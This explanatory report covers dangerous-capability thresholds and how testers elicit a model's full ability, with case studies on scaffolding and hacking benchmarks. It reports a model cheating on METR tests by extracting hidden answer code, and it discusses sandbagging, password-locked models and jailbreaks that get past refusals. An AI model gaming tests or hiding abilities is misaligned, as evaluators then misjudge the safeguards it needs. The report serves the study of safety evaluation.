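# AI capability thresholds and the problem of improving elicitation

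## Capability thresholds and how models are tested against them

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer, or a rule that binds developers, requires further safeguards. Most existing thresholds concern hacking, AI research that a model carries out by itself, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a document that lists the abilities the company watches for in its most advanced ("frontier") models and describes what it will do if it finds them.

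To apply a threshold, testers have to find out what a model can do, and the result depends on how hard they try. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, and it can make a large difference. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports how one recent model did on hacking tasks under different limits on tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes (typically a short word or part of a longer one). With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the model could finish tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes, with 80% reliability. When the testers raised the limit to 50 million, the length of task it could finish at that reliability rose to about 4 hours.

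### The if-then form

Thresholds are usually part of a conditional commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Its worked example is a model that could act as an expert adviser to someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon, and give that person a substantial chance of success. The developer could release such a model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and would have to store the model's weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to reach them. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

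A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it responds to any input. They need separate protection because anyone who has a copy can run the model privately and train its refusals away, without the safeguards a company may put around the model on its website.

The conditional form appeals partly because people can accept it even if they disagree about when, or whether, a model will have the capability. The expensive safeguards are required only for models that have the capability, so people who expect such a model soon also expect the safeguards soon. People who think no such model will ever come expect to pay for little more than the testing.

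A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can meet that threshold by planning and executing novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI also placed the model at its High threshold for biology and chemistry. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The test result determines how much protection a model needs, so if a test underestimates a dangerous model, the model is released with too little protection.

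### From a threat to a judgement

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could act as the weapons adviser described earlier. Testers start by defining the threat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, lists what they have to specify, including the harmful outcome, the actor, the actor's existing resources and the bottleneck that the model would remove. The same model can help one actor a great deal and another hardly at all. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does not remove the bottleneck for an actor who lacks centrifuges. For the weapons adviser, the actor might be a determined person with some time and money but no relevant training, and the bottleneck might be laboratory skill.

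The most direct experiment would give a group of such people the model and basic equipment, tell them to produce and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had everything except the model. Because nobody can run that experiment, testers use proxy tasks, which resemble parts of the threat and are safe to carry out. In the most expensive ones, participants do real laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. In the cheapest, the model answers questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and testers compare its answers with those of specialists. Simulations fall between these in cost. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's published description of one, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its own results.

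The choice of proxy can change the answer. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Anyone who had only the first result would have thought the models far more useful to a novice than the second suggests. (The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer ones would do.)

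Testers also need to decide what result would count as dangerous, preferably before they see any. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) calls for thresholds clear enough that experts who look at the results can agree on whether the model has crossed them. Its cyber security example is a model that writes malicious code and spreads through a network from the inside, with a high probability of evading standard security products. In biology, thresholds are usually based on human performance. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, if a novice using the model still performs well below expert level on the key technical tasks, developers have some evidence that those tasks remain a bottleneck.

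Developers train the public version of a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score from that version could reflect either a lack of knowledge or a refusal to answer. Testers therefore prefer a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing. Testing this version is fairly realistic, because attackers with modest resources can often get past refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass them) or a little extra training. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of several variants of one underlying model. One had its biological classifiers (separate filters around the model) switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set used in the public version. SecureBio had little time to learn how to get the best performance from the new model. It received access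 on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

### The four means of elicitation

With the tasks and the model version settled, the testers try to raise the model's performance. They have four means of doing so:

- *Prompting* changes the text that the model reads, for instance by adding clearer instructions, worked examples or a request to reason step by step, and leaves the weights as they were.
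- *Scaffolding* changes the software around the model, which can give it tools such as a command line or a web browser, a memory, and a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again; the weights again stay the same.
- *Fine-tuning* trains the model further, on examples of the task or on examples of compliance with requests it used to refuse, and is the only one of the four that changes the weights.
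- *Inference compute* is the computation that the model uses while it works, and testers raise it by allowing more tokens for one attempt or by allowing more attempts, with the weights unchanged.

Testers usually combine these methods because, for example, a larger token budget does little for a model that loses track of its earlier work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes very long cyber tests run with the security company Irregular. For these, AISI added a tool that condensed the history of each attempt to fit what the model could read at once. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, set-ups with several cooperating agents and access to whichever tools help most.

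Elicitation has no natural end point, because a tester can nearly always try another prompt or pay for another run. Skill matters as well as money. The Carnegie Endowment recommends using people with long experience of getting strong performance out of models, and giving them enough time to do it.

### Scores and decisions

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so testers repeat each task and report the share of attempts that succeed, ideally with an error margin and a human result for comparison. On long tasks, they can also measure partial progress. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, so a model that completes only half the steps still provides evidence of its capability. AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, because otherwise readers can't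 tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or tight limits.

Deciding what the scores imply about the threshold then requires judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives an example. The company distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which relate to making new ones. It treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, after comparing the model's pattern of strengths and failures with a written description of the threshold rather than relying on a single score. Across the whole set of evaluations, the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had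 already applied to two other models at that level.

Few models go through every kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum roughly orders the tests by expense. If a model is plainly behind the frontier, developers can often clear it within days by using automated benchmarks to show that it is weaker than a model they have already judged safe. For models closer to a threshold, they test for particular bottleneck skills, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks and sometimes longer. The most direct evidence comes from simulations of a large part of a threat, in which human participants work with and without the model, but these are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for each release. In practice, the three kinds of test often overlap.

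### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one

If a model completes a task, at least one combination of prompt, scaffold, training and budget works, but if it fails, testers learn only that the combinations they tried did not. Failed attempts can't prove that the model lacks the ability, because testers would have to rule out every other combination, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

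Most of the possible causes of a failure are mundane. The prompt may have been poor or a tool missing. The model may have refused, or run out of tokens while solving the task. If testers make only a few attempts, they can miss an ability that shows up one time in twenty. They also have to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A failure can also become outdated, because a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools released later, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

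A pass can also be misleading. The model may have memorised the solution, or a very similar one, from its training data, so test designers try to keep their tasks off the public web. The proxy task may also be easier than the real one. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on one of AISI's simulated networks, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but cautioned that its simulations lack security features found in real environments. These errors are easier to correct than a false failure, because testers have a particular success to examine and can check whether it carries over to a new or harder task.

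Developers rely on a model's test failures as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. This is sensible because most current tests set a task that is easier than the threat itself. A model that could advise a weapons-maker through a whole project could presumably answer hard questions about biology, so a model that cannot answer them could not advise the weapons-maker. However, the test shows only that the model did not answer the questions, and the argument requires that it cannot. Serious elicitation is the best available way to reduce that uncertainty. Once models start to pass the easy tests, the argument no longer applies, and testers need harder and more expensive ones.

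The if-then form does not define when a model "has" capability X, and there are two competing definitions. Under a specified-effort threshold, a model has the capability if it reaches the dangerous level under an elicitation procedure that the testers fixed in advance. Under a best-achievable threshold, it has the capability if any elicitation method could bring it to that level, including methods nobody has tried yet.

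## What it means to say that a model has a capability

Neither the specified-effort definition nor the best-achievable definition explains why a result under one elicitation method should reveal anything about the model itself. Researchers disagree about this. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This makes capabilities easy to measure, but it also means that a model with a low score lacks the capability, even if everyone suspects that a better prompt would raise the score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a latent property, which is not directly observed but explains and predicts success across tasks. This is closer to what people mean when they worry about a dangerous model, but it requires explaining how test results are evidence of the latent property.

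In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give the most detailed account of this kind, starting from philosophical work on human abilities. Roughly, they think a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it "tried". Much of their argument concerns what "tried" could mean for a language model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses their definition.

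### What belongs to the model and what belongs to the test

To say what a model can do, testers first have to decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. To hold a conversation, that function needs other software to split the text into tokens, then repeatedly turn the scores into probabilities and pick a token. A commercial product may add a hidden opening prompt, filters on inputs and outputs, and programs that run the code the model writes. Harding and Sharadin count all of this, along with the wording of the prompt, as background conditions of the test.

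They regard the line between the model and the conditions as largely a convention and offer a "fixed point" rule for drawing it. Under this rule, it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same across all evaluations of that model, and as part of the conditions if testers vary it. When a scaffold chains many model calls together in complicated ways, it seems appropriate to them to treat the combination as a new model. So two companies that hold different things fixed may be testing different models under the same name, and a statement that "the model" is below a threshold is unclear until the tester says what they held fixed.

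### From one success to reliable success

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To test him, somebody has to choose the vases and decide what counts as a right answer. A poor choice can spoil the test from the start. If all the vases come from the Yuan dynasty, Kevin's success is evidence about Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. (Proxy tasks in biology carry the same risk.)

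Suppose the vases are suitable. In the naive test, Kevin judges one vase under one set of conditions, and he counts as having the ability if he judges it correctly and lacking it if he doesn't. This test fails because Kevin might be lucky. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the problem with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of giving any answer that a real language model gives. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10^100 attempts. Under the naive test, that one lucky run would prove the ability, although UNIFORM can do almost nothing. A model therefore has to succeed reliably across a range of questions. Harding and Sharadin don't say how often, and they note that for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, a single situation in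 which the model produces them may be cause for concern.

With many vases, Kevin can still fail for reasons unrelated to his expertise, perhaps because he is distracted or the room is dark. Cognitive scientists call the ability he keeps in such cases *competence* and its expression on a particular occasion *performance*, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Language models show large gaps between the two. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which changing how the text was split into tokens significantly improved models' scores on abstract puzzles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't use the format a test requires to answer a question about somebody's false belief, but may still show the competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative answers.

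Performance can also exceed competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes by cheating with a knowledgeable student who fails because of anxiety. Psychologists who study people look for both kinds of error, but according to the paper, researchers who study language models almost always look only for the first. For capability thresholds, the second error is more dangerous because it leaves a capable model with too few safeguards.

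These points suggest a better definition, which Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis. Under this definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds in some set of background conditions. They think most people who work on machine learning already assume something like this. Kevin's failure in a dark room then doesn't show that he lacks the ability, because he may succeed in a bright one.

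The name comes from a standard theory of the word "can", on which a person can do something if the relevant facts are compatible with her doing it. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, argue that this condition is too weak. In their example, Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. Nothing about her or her surroundings rules it out, yet her claim isn't clearly true. *Ability and Possibility* argues that many of the theory's problems arise because it treats accidental success as proof of ability. Harding and Sharadin's version avoids the problem with Susie because it requires reliable success, but it still counts a model as capable if the model succeeds reliably for the wrong reason.

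### The conditional analysis

Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has memorised their labels. Or he might be sorting them by condition, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Researchers have found both problems in language models. An early model called BERT did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but largely by using three simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples in which the rules gave the wrong answer. Another group found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs.

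Harding and Sharadin also use a simpler example. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the two numbers.

To exclude such cases, they add a condition to the orthodox analysis. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across questions when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at the task. They say that the model "tries" when its output is best explained this way, without claiming that it has intentions.

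One proposed behavioural test checks whether a model is trying to do a task. Testers first change something that matters to the task, which should change the output, and then change something that doesn't matter, which should leave the output alone. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34, and it could be either adding or following an instruction to output 57. If testers change the question to 24 plus 34, a model that is adding will answer 58, whereas a model that is following the instruction will still answer 57. If they only reword the original question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?", a model that is adding will still answer 57.

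The full protocol has these steps:

1. Choose a way of testing the task and generate many questions.
2. Run the questions under several sets of background conditions.
3. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, to every output, and discard the outputs that were not directed at the task.
4. Conclude that the model has the capability if it reliably succeeds, under at least one set of conditions, on the outputs that remain.

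Harding and Sharadin warn that the conclusion becomes less reliable as testers discard more outputs. They also accept that the behavioural test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text matters, so testers may have no irrelevant change to make. For such tasks, testers may need to examine the model's internal computation.

The protocol handles refusals well. If a model declines to explain how to grow a virus, its output isn't an attempt to explain, so testers discard it instead of counting it as a failure. Sandbagging is harder to handle. A model might deliberately give every sum as one too high, answering 58 for 23 plus 34 and 59 for 24 plus 34. Because rewording the question wouldn't change these answers, the behavioural test would classify them as failed attempts at addition. Under the definition itself, they don't count against the model, because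 "the sum plus one" explains them better than "addition with mistakes". But testers would have to notice the pattern first, and a model that sandbagged less regularly would be much harder to catch.

### Fine-tuning under this account

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, and see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and training a new model that starts from the old weights. Strictly speaking, if testers fine-tune a model and it then passes, the capability belongs to the new model. They soften this considerably in a footnote. If a model starts succeeding after very little computation compared with its original training, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. The amount of computation needed might also measure how hard the capability is to elicit. They don't say how little is "very little". This matters for experiments on password-locked models,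 which researchers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests by having people choose between pairs of outputs and then adjusting the model towards their preferences. Harding and Sharadin think this usually leaves a harmful capability in place but makes the model try to use it less often. Their evidence is that the training makes few updates to the weights, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it, even when well-meant, and that suitable prompts get around it.

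Whether the retrained model counts as new makes little practical difference for a capability threshold. A developer deciding how well to guard the weights has to consider what a thief could turn the model into, as well as what it does now.

### Generic and specific ability

Some disagreements about capabilities are really about circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball. She has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. Without a racquet and miles from any court, she would lack the specific ability but keep the general one. Harding and Sharadin use the term *generic ability* for what a model can do apart from any particular occasion, and distinguish it from what the model can do in the setting where people will use it.

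They apply the distinction to an imaginary content filter that blocks every harmful output. The product, which consists of the model and the filter, can't produce the harmful output, but the model keeps its generic ability to do so. In a similar case from Mandelkern and colleagues' paper, a vase is in bubble wrap that its owner can't remove at the moment. The owner can't break the vase right now by dropping it, but is still able to break it in the general sense. If-then commitments rely on both ideas, because the threshold usually concerns the model's generic ability, and safeguards such as filters remove the specific ability from the product.

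A model can also have a specific ability without the general one. Kevin could do his job well at an auction house that handles only vases he has memorised, even though he couldn't judge an unfamiliar vase. Harding and Sharadin would say that he lacks the general ability to detect forgeries. Some threats, though, require only the specific ability. If a model has memorised a complete and correct protocol for making a pathogen, an attacker who wants that pathogen gains as much as if the model had worked it out. Testers who discard memorised answers would underestimate this danger.

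The *Stanford Encyclopedia* also separates "global" abilities, which a person can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, from "local" ones, which need particular conditions. A dangerous capability that appears only with one unusual prompt is very local. It still meets Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires only one set of conditions.

### Two standard objections

The conditional analysis of ability is much older than language models. In its simplest form, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Philosophers have objected that this rules out some abilities people have and credits them with others they lack, and Mandelkern and colleagues retell the best-known examples. In J. L. Austin's example, a skilled golfer named Jones misses an easy shot onto the green. He tried and failed, so the simple analysis implies that he couldn't make the shot, but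 most people would say that he could. In Keith Lehrer's example, Larry has such a severe phobia of red candy that nothing could induce him to take a piece. He would succeed if he tried, so the simple analysis implies that he can take one, although he seems unable to.

Austin's golfer is not a serious problem for Harding and Sharadin's account, because they require reliable success across many questions and can accept an occasional miss. Mandelkern and colleagues treat general abilities in a similar way. On their view, a person has a general ability to do something if she can do it in a suitable proportion of normal situations, and that proportion depends on the context. For example, the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a very difficult kind of shot even if he misses it half the time.

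Testers must decide how often a model has to succeed at a task to count as capable of it, and for threats that rate can be low. Suppose a model writes working malicious code in one attempt out of twenty. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. A 5% success rate may therefore be reliable enough for an attacker who can easily check which attempt worked.

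Larry's phobia is a more serious problem. Harding and Sharadin imagine refusal training so thorough that no prompt could get the model to try a harmful task. Most people would say the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. To fix this, they suggest using an account from Mandelkern and colleagues, who say that a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and trying that action would lead her to do the thing in question. Taking the candy isn't practically available to Larry. Harding and Sharadin propose to measure availability for a language model by the probability that it produces outputs that amount to the action.

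The case is hypothetical for now, because determined users still get past refusals. If it arose, the repair would give a sensible result for a model that people can only prompt, but it would be a poor guide to protecting the weights, because further training could make the model try again.

### Why no finite test shows that a capability is absent

The biggest problem for testers, which neither objection addresses, is the phrase "some set of background conditions". Under this definition, a model lacks an ability only if no set would work, so failed tests are weak evidence that it lacks one. Harding and Sharadin's protocol has evaluators try only "several" sets.

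The search is too large to complete even for prompts alone. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts that are 1,000 tokens long. Most are gibberish, but testers have no general way to list the useful ones, and scaffolds add further possibilities without any clear limit. Random sampling can show that a randomly chosen prompt rarely works, but skilled users don't choose their prompts at random. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls establishing the absence of a capability particularly challenging because performance depends partly on how skilfully the user asks.

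The requirement that the model "tries" excludes prompts that give the model the answer to repeat, but it does not limit the number of legitimate prompts. A definition with no limits also risks being empty, since almost any model might qualify with enough help.

In another of Mandelkern and colleagues' examples, Lizzie may press only one of 100 buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize. She doesn't know that the winning button is the seventh. If "can" depends on what Lizzie knows, it isn't clearly true that she can win. If it depends on all the facts, she can, because she only has to press button seven. An undiscovered prompt is like the seventh button, except that testers and attackers can keep trying prompts. Judged by all the facts, a model has the capability if the prompt exists, even if nobody has found it, but judged by what testers know, there is no basis for saying so until somebody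 finds it.

### Attainable performance

The obvious response is to limit the conditions by saying which methods count and how much testers may spend. Some notation makes this precise:

- *M* is a model, identified by its weights at the start of testing.
- *e* is an elicitation procedure, which specifies the prompt, the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and any fine-tuning.
- *s(M,e)* is the score that the model would average over many runs of that procedure.
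- *c(e)* is what the procedure costs, in a fixed unit such as dollars at constant prices.
- *E_t* is the set of procedures that people know at time *t*.

The attainable performance of model *M*, with budget *b* at time *t*, is then the best score that any known and affordable procedure would produce:

**A(M,b,t) = the maximum of s(M,e) over all e in E_t with c(e) ≤ b**

Because *e* can include fine-tuning, this credits the original model with results that Harding and Sharadin would credit to a new one. That suits thresholds, since a developer has to protect the original weights.

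Attainable performance can't fall when the budget grows. A $2,000 budget allows every procedure that a $1,000 budget allows, and perhaps some new ones, so the maximum can't be lower. Attainable performance also can't fall over time as long as nobody forgets a method, because every procedure in *E_t* is then also in the set for any later date.

Suppose a plain prompt costs $100 and scores 20%, a good scaffold costs $1,000 and scores 45%, and a clumsy scaffold costs $2,000 and scores 30%. Attainable performance is 20% with a budget of $100 and 45% with $1,000. It is still 45% with $2,000, because testers can ignore the clumsy scaffold. If next year somebody publishes a better prompt that costs $100 and scores 50%, attainable performance rises to 50% at all three budgets, although the model's weights haven't changed.

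Suppose a threshold counts a model as dangerous when *A(M,b,t)* reaches some level *T*. A model that reaches *T* stays at or above it for every larger budget and every later date, so a larger budget or a later date can change the verdict from "lacks the capability" to "has the capability", but never back. The best-achievable definition removes the limits on *b* and *t*, whereas the specified-effort definition uses *s(M,e)* for one fixed procedure and excludes later discoveries.

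The rule has some exceptions. Attainable performance can fall if costs are in current prices and computation becomes more expensive, or if a company withdraws a tool that a procedure needs. Testers also never observe *A* itself. They try only some of the known procedures, so the best true score among those is at most *A*, and any shortfall is part of the elicitation gap. Random variation can push the measured score upward. If testers try 50 prompts on the same small set of tasks and report the best score, some of that prompt's lead is probably due to luck. They can correct for this by running the winning prompt again on new tasks. A published finding that a model has a capability can therefore be wrong, and later tests can overturn it even if attainable performance never fell.

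### What counts as a success

The score *s(M,e)* also depends on what testers count as a success. Even with the same model, procedure and budget, a different scoring rule can produce very different results.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that task length is the time a human would need, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 10 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a full day.

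GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
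|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | none given |

If testers discard attempts that involve cheating, the success rate falls between the rates they would get by counting those attempts as failures or as successes. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. The success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%, if cheating counts as failure. It is 3 out of 6, or 50%, if testers discard the cheating, and 7 out of 10, or 70%, if cheating counts as success.

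Discarding the cheating attempts is also the treatment closest to Harding and Sharadin's protocol, since extracting a hidden answer isn't an attempt to write the software. Harding and Sharadin also warn against discarding too much, and METR's results support that warning. Without the cheating attempts, METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

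How to score cheating should depend on the threshold. If the threshold is about AI research, a stolen answer is little evidence of whether the model could have done the work. If it is about hacking, breaking into the part of the test environment that holds the answer may be evidence of the dangerous ability, and scoring it as a failure would hide that. METR thinks the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat.

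METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

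## How prompting, tools and scaffolding change what a fixed model can do

Prompting, scaffolding and extra inference compute can greatly change a model's score without changing its weights. On one hacking benchmark, such methods raised a model's score from 5% to 100%. On a set of command-line tasks, a popular prompting method cut another model's score by more than half.

### How each technique works

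Testers can put a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model what the task is and what an answer should look like, and the model continues the pattern. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) cite results for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. On a group of language-understanding tasks, a version with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) outscored one with 175 billion when only the smaller version was given solved examples. The smallest versions gained little from examples.

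Step-by-step reasoning helps because a model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer a long arithmetic problem immediately, it can't work through all the intermediate steps. If the prompt tells it to reason first, it writes down each intermediate result and can use it to work out the next one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that reasoning this way makes a response up to ten times as expensive.

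Tools take over work that language models do badly. The model writes a request, such as a calculation or a search, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input. An agent loop repeats this many times, so the model can detect a mistake and try something else. In *InterCode* (2023), GPT-4 solved 9.1% of database query tasks with one attempt, and 73.7% when it could make up to ten attempts and see what each one returned.

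*InterCode* also tested ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes a thought before each action. Compared with a plain loop, ReAct raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate on database tasks from 47.3% to 58.7%, but lowered it on command-line tasks from 46.5% to 20.5%. Testers who try only one method, even a well-regarded one, can therefore badly underestimate a model.

Finally, testers can have the model produce several answers and select one. The simplest rule is a majority vote, in which a model that answers "5" fifty times and "4" twenty times submits "5". Another option is to train a second model to rate the answers. Hacking tasks often need neither, because ordinary software can check whether an attempt worked. Selection always uses extra inference compute, because the model has to generate several answers for each one it submits.

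### Project Naptime

The best-known case of better scaffolding overturning a low score dates from 2024 and involves models that are now obsolete. Meta had released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Every model did poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test itself was limiting the models' performance. It gave a model the whole source code and required an answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning.

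Their own scaffold, Project Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a way to report a result, which software then checked. The model could take up to 16 steps in each attempt. These are the scores on the "buffer overflow" tasks, where 1.00 is the maximum:

| Set-up | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, as published | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Original test, rerun with 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.01 |
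| Original test, rerun with 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Extra attempts explain little of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement, because 20 attempts at the original test raised its score only to 0.20. The table also shows that the two models scored nearly the same on the original test, although one was far more capable in a good scaffold. This is a problem for developers who clear a new model by showing that it does no better than an older one they consider safe, because if the scaffold is poor enough, both models will fail and the new one will look just as harmless.

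Glazunov and Brand also added a sentence to the prompt saying that the model had to exploit a vulnerability, which the original prompt had left out. This raised the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts.

Their second result is an increase from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tasks, but 0.24 was the previous top score, and GPT-4 Turbo had originally scored 0.16. They had also added software that detects crashes more consistently, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32. Some of the programs turned out to have an easy, unintended solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with 20 attempts at the original prompt and 0.55 with 20 attempts in Naptime. The gain from the scaffold is still large, but less than half the size of the headline increase.

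Glazunov and Brand did not claim that the models were ready for professional work, since each puzzle was small and always contained a bug. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that Project Zero later went beyond the benchmark, using a system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unreported vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored no more than 0.02 on the original buffer overflow test.

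*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses Naptime to argue that tests establish only lower bounds on capability. Nothing in the original testers' data indicated that a score of 1.00 was achievable.

### InterCode-CTF

The results on InterCode-CTF, another hacking benchmark, are also dated, but they show how hard it can be to separate the effect of a better scaffold from that of a better model. The benchmark has 100 exercises from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site, and each requires the model to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. In 2023, the benchmark's creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0. That September, an agent called EnIGMA, which had specialised interactive tools, solved 72 out of 100. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain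 Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 out of 85.

Scaffolding accounts for only part of the rise from 40% to 95%, because the models and tasks also changed. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 exercises, most of which needed internet resources that no longer existed. When they reran GPT-4 in the original style on the remaining 85, it again solved 40, or 47%.

Their experiments with GPT-4o allow a cleaner comparison. In the basic design, the model could take ten actions, saw only its last five steps and got at most 500 characters of each result. It solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. The researchers then gave it its full history, more turns, commonly used software and a format that prevented badly formed commands. They also added ReAct and a planning step.

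The final design used a stronger model, o1-preview, to write the plan, so the score of 81 can't be credited to GPT-4o alone. When GPT-4o also wrote the plan, the system solved 79 tasks with five attempts at each. GPT-4o, with the same weights, had previously solved 43 with ten attempts at each.

No single component explains the increase. The final design solved eight fewer tasks when the researchers returned to the old way of reading the model's commands, four fewer when they reduced the limit from 30 turns to ten, and three fewer without the extra software. The components probably compensate partly for each other, so removing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

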